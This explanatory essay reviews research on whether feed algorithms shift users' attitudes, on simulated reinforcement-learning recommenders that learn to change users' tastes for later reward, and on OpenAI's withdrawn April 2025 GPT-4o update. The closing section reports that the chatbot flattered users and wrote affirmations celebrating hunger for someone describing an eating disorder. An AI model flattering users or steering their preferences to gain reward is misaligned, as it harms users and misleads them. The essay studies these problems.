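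This drawback may be avoidable. When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility towards the other side fell sharply, and users did not get more tweets from their own side. The simulation also had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by engagement ranking, whereas a platform could look for civil tweets from political opponents among millions.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar mismatch in the autumn of 2024. They asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts those users followed. Users' values had an average rank correlation of 0.302 with the values in these posts, but −0.150 with the values that X's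 ranking favoured, on a scale from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. The negative correlation was mainly among Democrats (−0.229). Among Republicans, the correlation was close to zero (−0.041 in the main study and 0.037 in a replication).

Epstein and his colleagues suspect that arguments are responsible. Users liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that did not. X's published formula had given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who replies to a post to disagree with it may therefore be shown more like it, much as Facebook users who clicked the angry face in protest saw more of what angered them. The evidence for this loop is thin, since it rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and the team says the mechanism still needs a causal test. The loop may also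 be weaker now. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the weights X published in August 2026 give a reply 5 points, down from 13.5.

### A chronological feed during the 2020 election

These audits could not show whether a feed changes people after they close the app. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American presidential election. The study moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and left a control group on the ordinary algorithm. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

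The change had large effects on what people saw and did. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that participants with the ordinary algorithm spent 73% more time a day on the platform than the average American user. Those with the chronological feed spent only 37% more, so the change cut their time by about a fifth. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) adds that the chronological-feed group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. Meta therefore had a good commercial reason to keep its algorithm.

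It is harder to say whether the chronological feed was healthier. On Facebook, uncivil posts fell by 43%, but political content rose by 15.2%. Content from untrustworthy sources, which started at 2.6% of the feed, rose by 68.8%.

Despite these changes, the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, in how far apart they stood on issues, or in affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party. The sample was large enough to detect a change of about 0.03 standard deviations in affective polarisation, so the study did not miss a sizeable effect for lack of participants.

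Two related experiments had similar results. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut political news by more than half and reduced participants' knowledge of the news, but did not significantly affect polarisation. Another team cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable change in any of the eight attitudes it had listed in advance.

### The dispute over the control group

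In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that Meta had altered its ordinary algorithm at the time of the experiment. Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi's team estimates that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

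By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could account for almost half of the algorithm's apparent benefit. Guess and colleagues found that the algorithm showed 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, or about 59 posts for every 100. Without the 24% cut, the algorithm would have shown about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), which is 22% less than the chronological feed. This assumes that the emergency changes explain the whole 24% and did not affect the chronological feed. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

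The objection applies most strongly to the claim that Facebook's algorithm normally protects users from misinformation, and less to the finding on attitudes, which Bagchi's team did not measure. Still, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily made safer. A comparison with the usual algorithm might have given different results, as Guess and colleagues acknowledged in general terms.

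Meta's role in the research was also disputed. The academics had the final say over what they published, and Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, as saying that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence, though Wagner considered the studies rigorous. The emergency changes also show that even when researchers register their plans in advance, a platform can alter its algorithm during the study without telling the public.

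### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiment could show only what happens when people lose an algorithm they already have. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of both gaining and losing one, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and 76% of the participants were using the algorithmic one. The team paid each person to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 Americans completed the study.

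This made two experiments. One compared people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm with those who stayed on the chronological feed. The other compared people who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed with those who stayed on the algorithm. The effects are again in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
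| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching on the algorithmic feed had small but noticeable effects. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to it considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The changes seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

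Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these effects. A small sample cannot explain this, because more than three times as many participants started with the algorithm as without it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm was about 20% more likely to show conservative posts and 3% more likely to show liberal ones. It showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists. If they later return to the chronological feed, they will still see posts from those accounts because they now follow them.

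The team tested this by checking what participants' chronological feeds would contain at the end of the study. Conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had never left the chronological feed. This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes, since their participants had already built their lists of friends and pages while using an algorithm. It may also explain why quitting a platform sometimes has political effects. When a separate team paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 election, support for Trump appeared to fall slightly, although the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

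The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The team did not ask any participant to switch the algorithm on and then off again, so the lasting effect on opinions is inferred from the accounts people followed. Users who had chosen the chronological feed also differed from the other group from the start, as they were slightly older, more likely to have been to college and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained after the team adjusted for such differences, but the team could not adjust for traits it had not measured, such as a stronger wish for control.

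### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed on Facebook and the two switches on X did not change how people felt about the other party. But a chronological feed is a poor test of whether hostile posts cause hostility, because it changes many things besides those posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a preprint of a study that *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the hostile posts.

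A browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. The 1,256 American participants used X normally for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order.

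Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A week with fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and a week with more made them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The team compares these effects to about three years' change in the average American's feelings. In short surveys inside the feed, anger also fell by about five points on a 100-point scale with fewer hostile posts and rose by about five with more. By the final survey, the emotional effects were no longer significant.

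The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts can make people more hostile, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the second only 23% more, yet their feelings changed by similar amounts. The intervals are wide, so the true effects could differ considerably.

The experiment also does not show that X's algorithm makes its users more hostile than a chronological feed would. Milli and colleagues found that the algorithm favoured hostile tweets, and Piccardi's team found that seeing more hostile posts makes users more hostile. But Gauthier and colleagues compared the two feeds directly and found no effect on affective polarisation. The feeds may have differed too little in hostility to matter over seven weeks.

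Removing hostile posts did not significantly reduce the time people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. If that is right, X could make its users less hostile without losing much engagement. However, the estimates were imprecise. People reshared 0.46% of posts when they saw fewer hostile ones, compared with 0.74% in the control group, a large difference that could still be due to chance. Engagement did fall in another field experiment, which hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and YouTube. It is not yet clear how much engagement a platform would lose by removing hostile posts.

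### What YouTube viewers look for themselves

Sceptics argue that researchers blame recommenders for what users would have sought out anyway. Their best example is YouTube, where people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, according to studies noted by Milli and colleagues. Those studies came after journalists and researchers had warned that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step towards political extremes.

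Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the influence of YouTube's recommendations from that of users' own choices. They built bots that first watched the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube would treat them as that person. One bot then continued with the videos the person had chosen, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always picking from YouTube's recommendations. Any difference between the first bot and the others would show what the person's own choices had added.

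On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users had. The gap was widest for people who watched the most partisan videos, so for them YouTube's recommender seems to have been a moderating influence. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video adapted after about thirty videos, while those on the home page changed more slowly.

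This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommender pulled most viewers towards extremes during the study period, which came after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, or about whether people watched more than they wanted to. The study also used bots, which cannot be persuaded by what they watch. A real viewer who finds a persuasive commentator through a recommendation may subscribe and later look for him by name. The comparison would then attribute those visits to the viewer's own taste, even if the recommender had helped to form it. The follow lists on X suggest that recommendations can shape later choices in this way.

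### What short experiments can miss

Most of these experiments lasted between a week and three months, and feeds may change people more slowly than that. The economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or less than 0.03 a year. The Meta experiment could detect changes of about 0.03, so it might have missed an effect that would be substantial over a decade. The University of St.Gallen's summary of the X experiment suggests that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, while political identities may take much longer.

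Habits take time to change too. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, a blog post about the Meta experiments, suggests that the fall in use built up over months. People with a chronological feed may have logged in and posted less, received fewer likes as a result, and then logged in even less. Tastes may also change slowly. In simulations reported in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), the range of what each user consumed gradually narrowed, but comparisons at a single moment did not show this.

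A longer experiment would still miss effects that depend on everyone having the same feed. When Guess and colleagues gave one person a chronological feed, her friends kept the algorithmic feed, which still affected what they shared with her. Publishers and politicians also had no reason to change what they wrote for a few thousand participants. When Facebook changed its formula for everyone in 2018, political parties told the company that they had responded with more negative posts. An experiment on individual users cannot detect this kind of change, because both groups see posts from the same writers.

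These arguments show only that the true effects could be larger than the measured ones. Effects can also fade, as the anger in Piccardi's experiment apparently did. And there is some evidence against a large, slow effect, since Boxell and his co-authors found that between 1996 and 2012, polarisation grew most among the Americans least likely to use the internet and social media.

### Why a changed opinion is not yet manipulation

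Suppose a Republican switches to X's algorithmic feed, reads several posts arguing that prosecutors are treating Trump unfairly, and comes to agree. X's ranking has changed his opinion, but he may have weighed the arguments and found them convincing, as he might have done after changing newspapers. Gauthier and colleagues measured changes in opinion without testing whether people had good reasons for them.

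Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that deliberately exploits a weakness. Piccardi's experiment provides some evidence of hidden influence, since 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. A feed can evidently change people's feelings without their knowing that anyone has altered it. There is much less evidence of intent. X's tilt towards conservative posts could reflect the preferences of its owner, Elon Musk, or simply which posts draw the most engagement. Gauthier and colleagues mention an earlier study that found a similar tilt at Twitter well before Musk bought it.

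Klenk's definition is easier to meet, because it requires only that whoever exerts the influence be indifferent to whether it helps a person see her reasons. Twitter's political tweets are a good candidate, since the ranking selected them for predicted engagement and users said they would rather have seen others. The fit is imperfect, because someone angered by a tweet may also learn something from it that she has reason to be angry about.

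If manipulation has to leave people worse off, whether a feed is manipulative depends on which outcomes researchers consider. Facebook's algorithm showed people more uncivil posts than the chronological feed did, but less content from untrustworthy sources. Researchers could test for manipulation more directly by showing participants how the ranking had changed their feeds and then asking whether they still held their new opinions. If most of them did, it would be harder to argue that the feed had bypassed their judgment.

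## Recommenders trained to keep users over time: simulations of preference shift

A recommender whose reward depends on months of use might get more reward by changing what its users like than by finding what they already like. The experiments on live feeds could not test this, because they measured how feeds affected people but did not show why the system had chosen the posts. Researchers have studied preference shifts mostly with simulated users. Their main concern is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, often over many steps.

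### Why changing the user can pay

Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, explains the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with the game Pac-Man. The state is the current situation, such as one frame of the game. The action is the next move, and the reward is the points that follow. Eating a power pellet brings few points immediately but lets the player eat the ghosts, so only a player who looks ahead has reason to value it. A system's horizon is how far ahead it counts rewards.

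For a video app, the state is what the system has recorded about a viewer, the action is the next video, and the reward might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Suppose a viewer likes gardening videos, but two prank videos in a row would give her a taste for pranks. That taste is easier to satisfy because she would like almost any prank video.

| Her taste | Chance she clicks a gardening video | Chance she clicks a prank video |
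|---|---|---|
| Gardening (at the start) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Pranks (after two prank videos) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Over ten steps, showing only gardening earns 10 × 0.5 = 5 clicks on average. Showing only pranks earns 0.2 + 0.2 + (8 × 0.8) = 6.8, with 0.6 fewer clicks than gardening in the first two steps and 2.4 more in the other eight. The two strategies tie at four steps, and pranks earn more over any longer horizon. Many systems have no fixed last step and multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ, for every step of delay. Pranks then earn a higher total discounted reward if 0.2 + 0.6γ² is more than 0.5, which requires γ to be above about 0.71.

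The calculation does not measure whether the viewer is better off. The same numbers could apply to a music service that introduces a listener to jazz, which he needs time to get used to but is later glad to know.

A system with a horizon of one step, which researchers call myopic, would never make the sacrifice, because she has a 0.5 chance of clicking on gardening today and only a 0.2 chance of clicking on pranks. But it can still change her taste. If she had started with a 0.55 chance of clicking on pranks, the myopic system would show them to get today's click, and her taste would shift just as far. It would show them even if the new taste made her click less later.

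### How a long horizon can return unnoticed

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that myopic training, in which a recommender maximises only its immediate reward, does not reliably prevent it from learning to shift users' preferences. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve a system's results but the system would not learn it, however long it trained. Shifting users' preferences can increase later rewards whatever the training horizon, and a one-step horizon hides this incentive. Changing the training method may reveal it again, even if the reward stays the same.

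Their simplest test of this is a game in which a program either cooperates or defects at each step. Defecting adds half a point at the current step and subtracts one point at the next. Always cooperating averages 0 points per step and always defecting averages −0.5, but a myopic program should defect because it counts only the current step.

Ordinary myopic programs did defect. The team then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each program was still myopic, but in large populations they often cooperated. Programs that had cooperated earlier were receiving the resulting reward when selection took place, so they were kept and copied. Even without selection, a simple learner with a horizon of one step kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous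 action, so it attributed the reward for having cooperated before to cooperating now.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site in which showing an article raises readers' interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see visit less. Population-based training made the site's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The audience typically ended up as a single type of reader. The team had built the drift in interests into the simulation, so the finding is only that population-based training increased it. This increase appeared only in programs that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly.

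The team tried rotating programs among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work on the news site.

Platforms do something loosely similar to this selection when they try several ranking formulas and keep the one with the best results. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video company Kuaishou all use automated searches to tune their formulas. These searches might also favour formulas that change users. But the effect on a real platform may be much weaker, because population-based training copies a program's entire learned behaviour, which makes it more powerful than most tuning methods.

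### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies recommenders whose designers want them to optimize over a long horizon. It uses "user tampering" to mean a recommender changing a user's opinions or tastes as part of a strategy to increase her later engagement.

The analysis starts with a causal diagram. To be accurate, the diagram has to include tastes that the system cannot observe. For example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because he saw his friends in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics next. With tastes included, the diagram shows that a recommendation can affect the system's reward directly, through a click, and also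 by changing the user's tastes.

In their terms, tampering is learnable if the system can increase its reward by changing users' tastes. The system exploits tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect tastes. This comparison is a useful stand-in for intent, but researchers can make it only in a simulation because no such world exists.

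In one simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. Each article from the opposing side makes her more likely to click on her own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. This effect is based on a 2018 field study in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

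Suppose each right-wing article raises her chance of clicking on left-wing ones by a tenth. Seven of them would raise it to the limit of 0.75. With this tampering, the recommender would get (7 × 0.1) + (23 × 0.75), or about 18 clicks, compared with 12 if her tastes had stayed the same and it had shown her only left-wing articles.

The trained recommender learned this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their tastes, the second quarter showing mostly right-wing articles, and the second half showing left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom the simulation did not allow it to polarise, it showed articles that matched their existing tastes. It followed the same three phases with kinds of partisan user that were not in its training.

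The trained recommender gained surprisingly little by tampering with users' preferences. A crude rule, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training kept arriving at the tampering strategy, although a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a platform might give up tampering without losing much reward. But the crude rule probably polarised some users too, since about a third of its random articles would have come from the opposing side.

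The simulation shows that a standard learning method can learn to tamper with users when tampering raises its reward. It does not show how often this would happen with real people, because the researchers wrote the rule that made users easier to please after an irritating article. Real readers might close the app instead. Sparr adds that an operator could deliberately reward a system for moving opinions, and he trained simulated recommenders to do so. He does not claim that any platform does this.

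### Predicting a recommender's effect before its release

One proposed remedy is to record a user's tastes at the start and reward the system for recommendations that suit those tastes. But if the user later became interested in politics through a friend, the system would keep recommending what she liked before. A better remedy has to distinguish the changes a recommender causes from those that would have happened anyway.

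Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) attempt this with a four-step method in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

1. **Learn how tastes change.** A neural network reads records of what users saw and what they chose. It estimates each user's tastes at the next step, and a formula converts the estimate into the chance that she picks each item on offer. Training adjusts the network until the choices it predicts match the recorded ones. The network never sees anyone's tastes, so the estimate depends on the formula being roughly right.
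2. **Simulate the new recommender.** The network estimates a user's present tastes, the new recommender offers her some items, and the simulation picks one for her. It adds that choice to her history and repeats the process. Many such runs show where her tastes would probably go, before any real person has used the recommender.
3. **Compare the result with "safe shifts".** These are changes that the designers trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the "natural" shift, which the team defines as the change that would happen if the user saw a random selection of items.
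4. **Penalise departures.** The recommender earns reward for pleasing the user as she is now, as she was at the start, and as she would have become under random recommendations. The experiments give all three equal weight.

The team measures distance from a safe shift as

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ(safe)]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is her tastes under the recommender, and uₜ(safe) is the tastes she would have had under the safe shift. Each product is the item's value according to one of these two sets of tastes, E averages over possible outcomes, and Σ adds up the steps. If the user now gives a prank video a value of 0.9, but would have given it 0.2 had her tastes shifted naturally, that step adds 0.7 to the distance.

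The team represented simulated users' tastes as directions on a circle, all starting near 130°. Users gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected the recommender to offer. The team made users more predictable, and therefore easier to satisfy, when their tastes lay in certain parts of the circle. The network learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each.

The table gives total rewards when the recommenders trained directly on these users.

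| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by "natural" tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, measured by users' tastes at the time. Measured by their initial tastes, what they consumed had slightly negative value. The long-horizon recommender had moved users' tastes into one small region of the circle. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but less strongly.

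The penalty kept users much closer to both safe shifts, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily. The penalised system's high sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the system was trained to maximise that sum.

A real platform would have to rely on the learned network, since it cannot see its users' tastes. A penalised recommender trained entirely on choices simulated by the network scored 15.52 with the "true" users, almost as high as before. The network was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It overestimated an unpenalised long-horizon system's total as 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, and its value by natural tastes as 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. It still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. A company could therefore use such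 a network to choose the less harmful of two recommenders, but should not rely on it to certify that either is harmless.

### What would a natural change of taste be?

Random recommendations are a questionable way to simulate how preferences would develop without a recommender. Ideally, researchers would compare users with people who could consider everything available and choose freely, but no such people exist. A random selection removes the recommender's choices but keeps the biases of the collection. If creators upload mostly prank videos because pranks have done well, a random feed will also be mostly pranks, and the viewer whose preferences are supposed to be natural will come to like them.

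*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) raises a deeper difficulty. Many theories define a person's true interests as what she would want if she were fully informed and had time to reflect. But valuing calm reflection is itself a preference, and some people feel that their true wishes come out in emotional moments. Franklin and colleagues add that people care how they acquire a taste. A listener might be happy to love jazz and still object to having learned to love it through a subliminal trick, even though the distance D would be the same if she had learned to love it from a good radio programme.

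*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on both the total change a system may cause and the change at any single step. Such limits could matter because, if the gardener's shift took ten prank videos instead of two, it would benefit the recommender only over a horizon of more than 20 steps. The limits still need a baseline, and the paper accepts that the right one depends on a person's culture and stage of development. When tastes can't be observed, it suggests comparing what people choose in the same fixed situation, which at least gives an auditor something to measure.

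Simulated users are also more passive than many real ones. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who consume less recommended content when it pulls their opinions away from their original views. Under some conditions, they prefer consuming less to carrying on as before. Such resistance would reduce what a recommender gains from tampering, at least with users who notice their opinions changing.

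### What companies have published

YouTube has used reinforcement learning since at least 2018, when *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues) described a production system that chooses among millions of videos. The state is a summary of a user's history, and the system adds up rewards from signals such as clicks and watch time over future steps. But *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), also from Google and YouTube, observed that most practical recommenders still estimated only immediate engagement, and tested a long-term alternative in live experiments on YouTube.

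YouTube's system could not experiment freely and learned from records of what earlier recommenders had shown, which may have made elaborate tampering harder than in the simulations. If the new version would show a video four times as often as the old ones did, each recorded showing counts four times. A complete correction would also multiply by the corresponding ratios for every later recommendation, but Chen and colleagues left those out because they would have made the results too erratic. Suppose the old recommender showed the gardener two pranks and then went back to gardening. With her new taste, she would click on fewer gardening videos, and the system would learn to associate pranks with fewer later clicks. It would be unlikely to discover that it should have kept showing them. This obstacle may be shrinking, since *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE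 with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction over several steps.

Wu and colleagues describe a newer Google system, which YouTube launched on its Watch page and then on its Home and Shorts pages. For each video it estimates the "lift", which is the future reward if the viewer clicks minus the future reward if she leaves the page without clicking. It ranks videos by

[P(click) ÷ (P(click) + P(leave))] × lift

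Suppose a lecture has a 30% chance of a click, a 10% chance of making her leave and a lift of 2. Its score is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. A clip with a 20% chance of a click, a 5% chance of making her leave and a lift of 3 scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The clip ranks first, although she is less likely to click on it, because of what the system predicts she will do afterwards.

In live tests lasting weeks, a simplified version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and accounting for the chance that viewers leave raised it by a further 0.66%. The reward measures viewers' satisfaction with what they watched, which is a better target than raw watch time. The system learns from only the past few days of behaviour, so it could hardly plan a change of taste that takes months. Wu and colleagues do not report whether viewers' tastes changed, and a satisfaction measure would not reveal it, because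 a viewer who has come to like pranks is satisfied with them.

Pinterest directly rewards its recommender for some changes in users' behaviour. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that the company has introduced rewards for deeper sessions and for getting people to use Pinterest beyond their established interests. These rewards increased engagement and retention in live tests. A user who came for recipes and took up pottery may welcome the change, but the company benefits whether or not they do.

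None of this establishes whether any large platform has trained a system that tampers with its users. To find out, an outsider would need to know the exact reward and horizon and be able to retrain the system under other conditions. The design papers and selected test results that the companies have published do not make that possible.

### Looking for shifts in real data

Researchers outside the platforms have tried to work with publicly available user data. In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019), Rakova and Chowdhury proposed a measure called barrier to exit, the effort a user has to make before a system recognises that her preferences have changed. They demonstrated it on film ratings.

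Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied the measure to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. He scored a reader's interest in a category, such as thrillers, by adding up her ratings in each period, with more weight for books that fit the category well. He counted a change of preference when her score fell from two standard deviations above her recent average to two below it. The barrier to exit is the sum of her scores in the periods between those two points. A reader who scores 6, 5 and 4 in three intervening periods has a barrier of 15, while one who scores 5 in a single intervening period has a barrier of 5.

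After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier had grown by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades. This is weak evidence for the theory that companies make users more predictable by making it harder for them to change, and Rystrøm says he has no "smoking gun". Amazon's recommendations probably depend more on browsing and purchases than on ratings. The measure covers only about 50,000 unusually active reviewers out of some 15 million, with few observations from the early years. It also cannot distinguish a reader whom Amazon kept steering back to thrillers from one who lost interest in them slowly. A growing supply of thrillers might produce the same trend.

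In contrast, an older study of the film site MovieLens, which Rystrøm cites, found that the range of films users saw narrowed slightly over time, but less for those who followed the recommendations. MovieLens is a university project that sells nothing, so the comparison with Amazon is imperfect.

A randomised experiment gives better evidence that a feed can make a temporary change in behaviour last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) followed users after a platform ran a short campaign for a social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender learned from the new behaviour and rearranged their feeds. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. Nobody had planned this, and ordinary retraining on recent clicks would be enough to produce it, even in a system without a long horizon.

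## A chatbot trained on users' approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Recommenders mostly infer what users like from their behaviour, but a chatbot's developer can also ask them. OpenAI, for example, lets ChatGPT users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 it used these ratings as an extra reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because of its sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

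### The release and the withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained that ChatGPT now praised almost anything. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

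By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations of the update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had been trying to improve the model's default personality and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of how it taught its models. In the second, published on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward based on these ratings. Both explanations can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time the company had added such a reward, and thought using thumbs-up data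 at all was risky.

### How a thumbs-up rewards flattery

To make a chat model, OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text, then trains it to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers many prompts, OpenAI scores each answer using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behavior after training depends on how much weight each signal gets.

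Suppose a user shows the chatbot a poor business plan, and the main reward is 0.3 points higher for a candid answer than for a flattering one. OpenAI then adds a signal based on users' ratings, which favours the flattering answer by 0.2. The candid answer still scores 0.1 higher overall. But if another change to the training also favours flattery by 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, although neither change would have been enough alone.

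These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes the same pattern. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not say how the reward signals were weighted, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

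The simulated recommenders that changed people's tastes had to give up some clicks early on to gain more later. A chatbot trained on users' approval doesn't have to make that trade-off, because users can rate an answer as soon as they read it. If a user rates advice about her business plan before she has shown the plan to a bank, her rating can reflect only how the answer felt, since she doesn't yet know how the advice will turn out.

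### Why testing did not stop it

OpenAI tested the update in four ways. The update did well on automated tests of ability and behaviour, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. A small share of real users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Only the staff who tried it by hand had doubts. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy itself.

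The company had to choose between its staff's impressions and the positive results of its user trial. It went with the trial results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that has learned to win users' approval will naturally do well on those measures.

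OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

### Models that singled out vulnerable users

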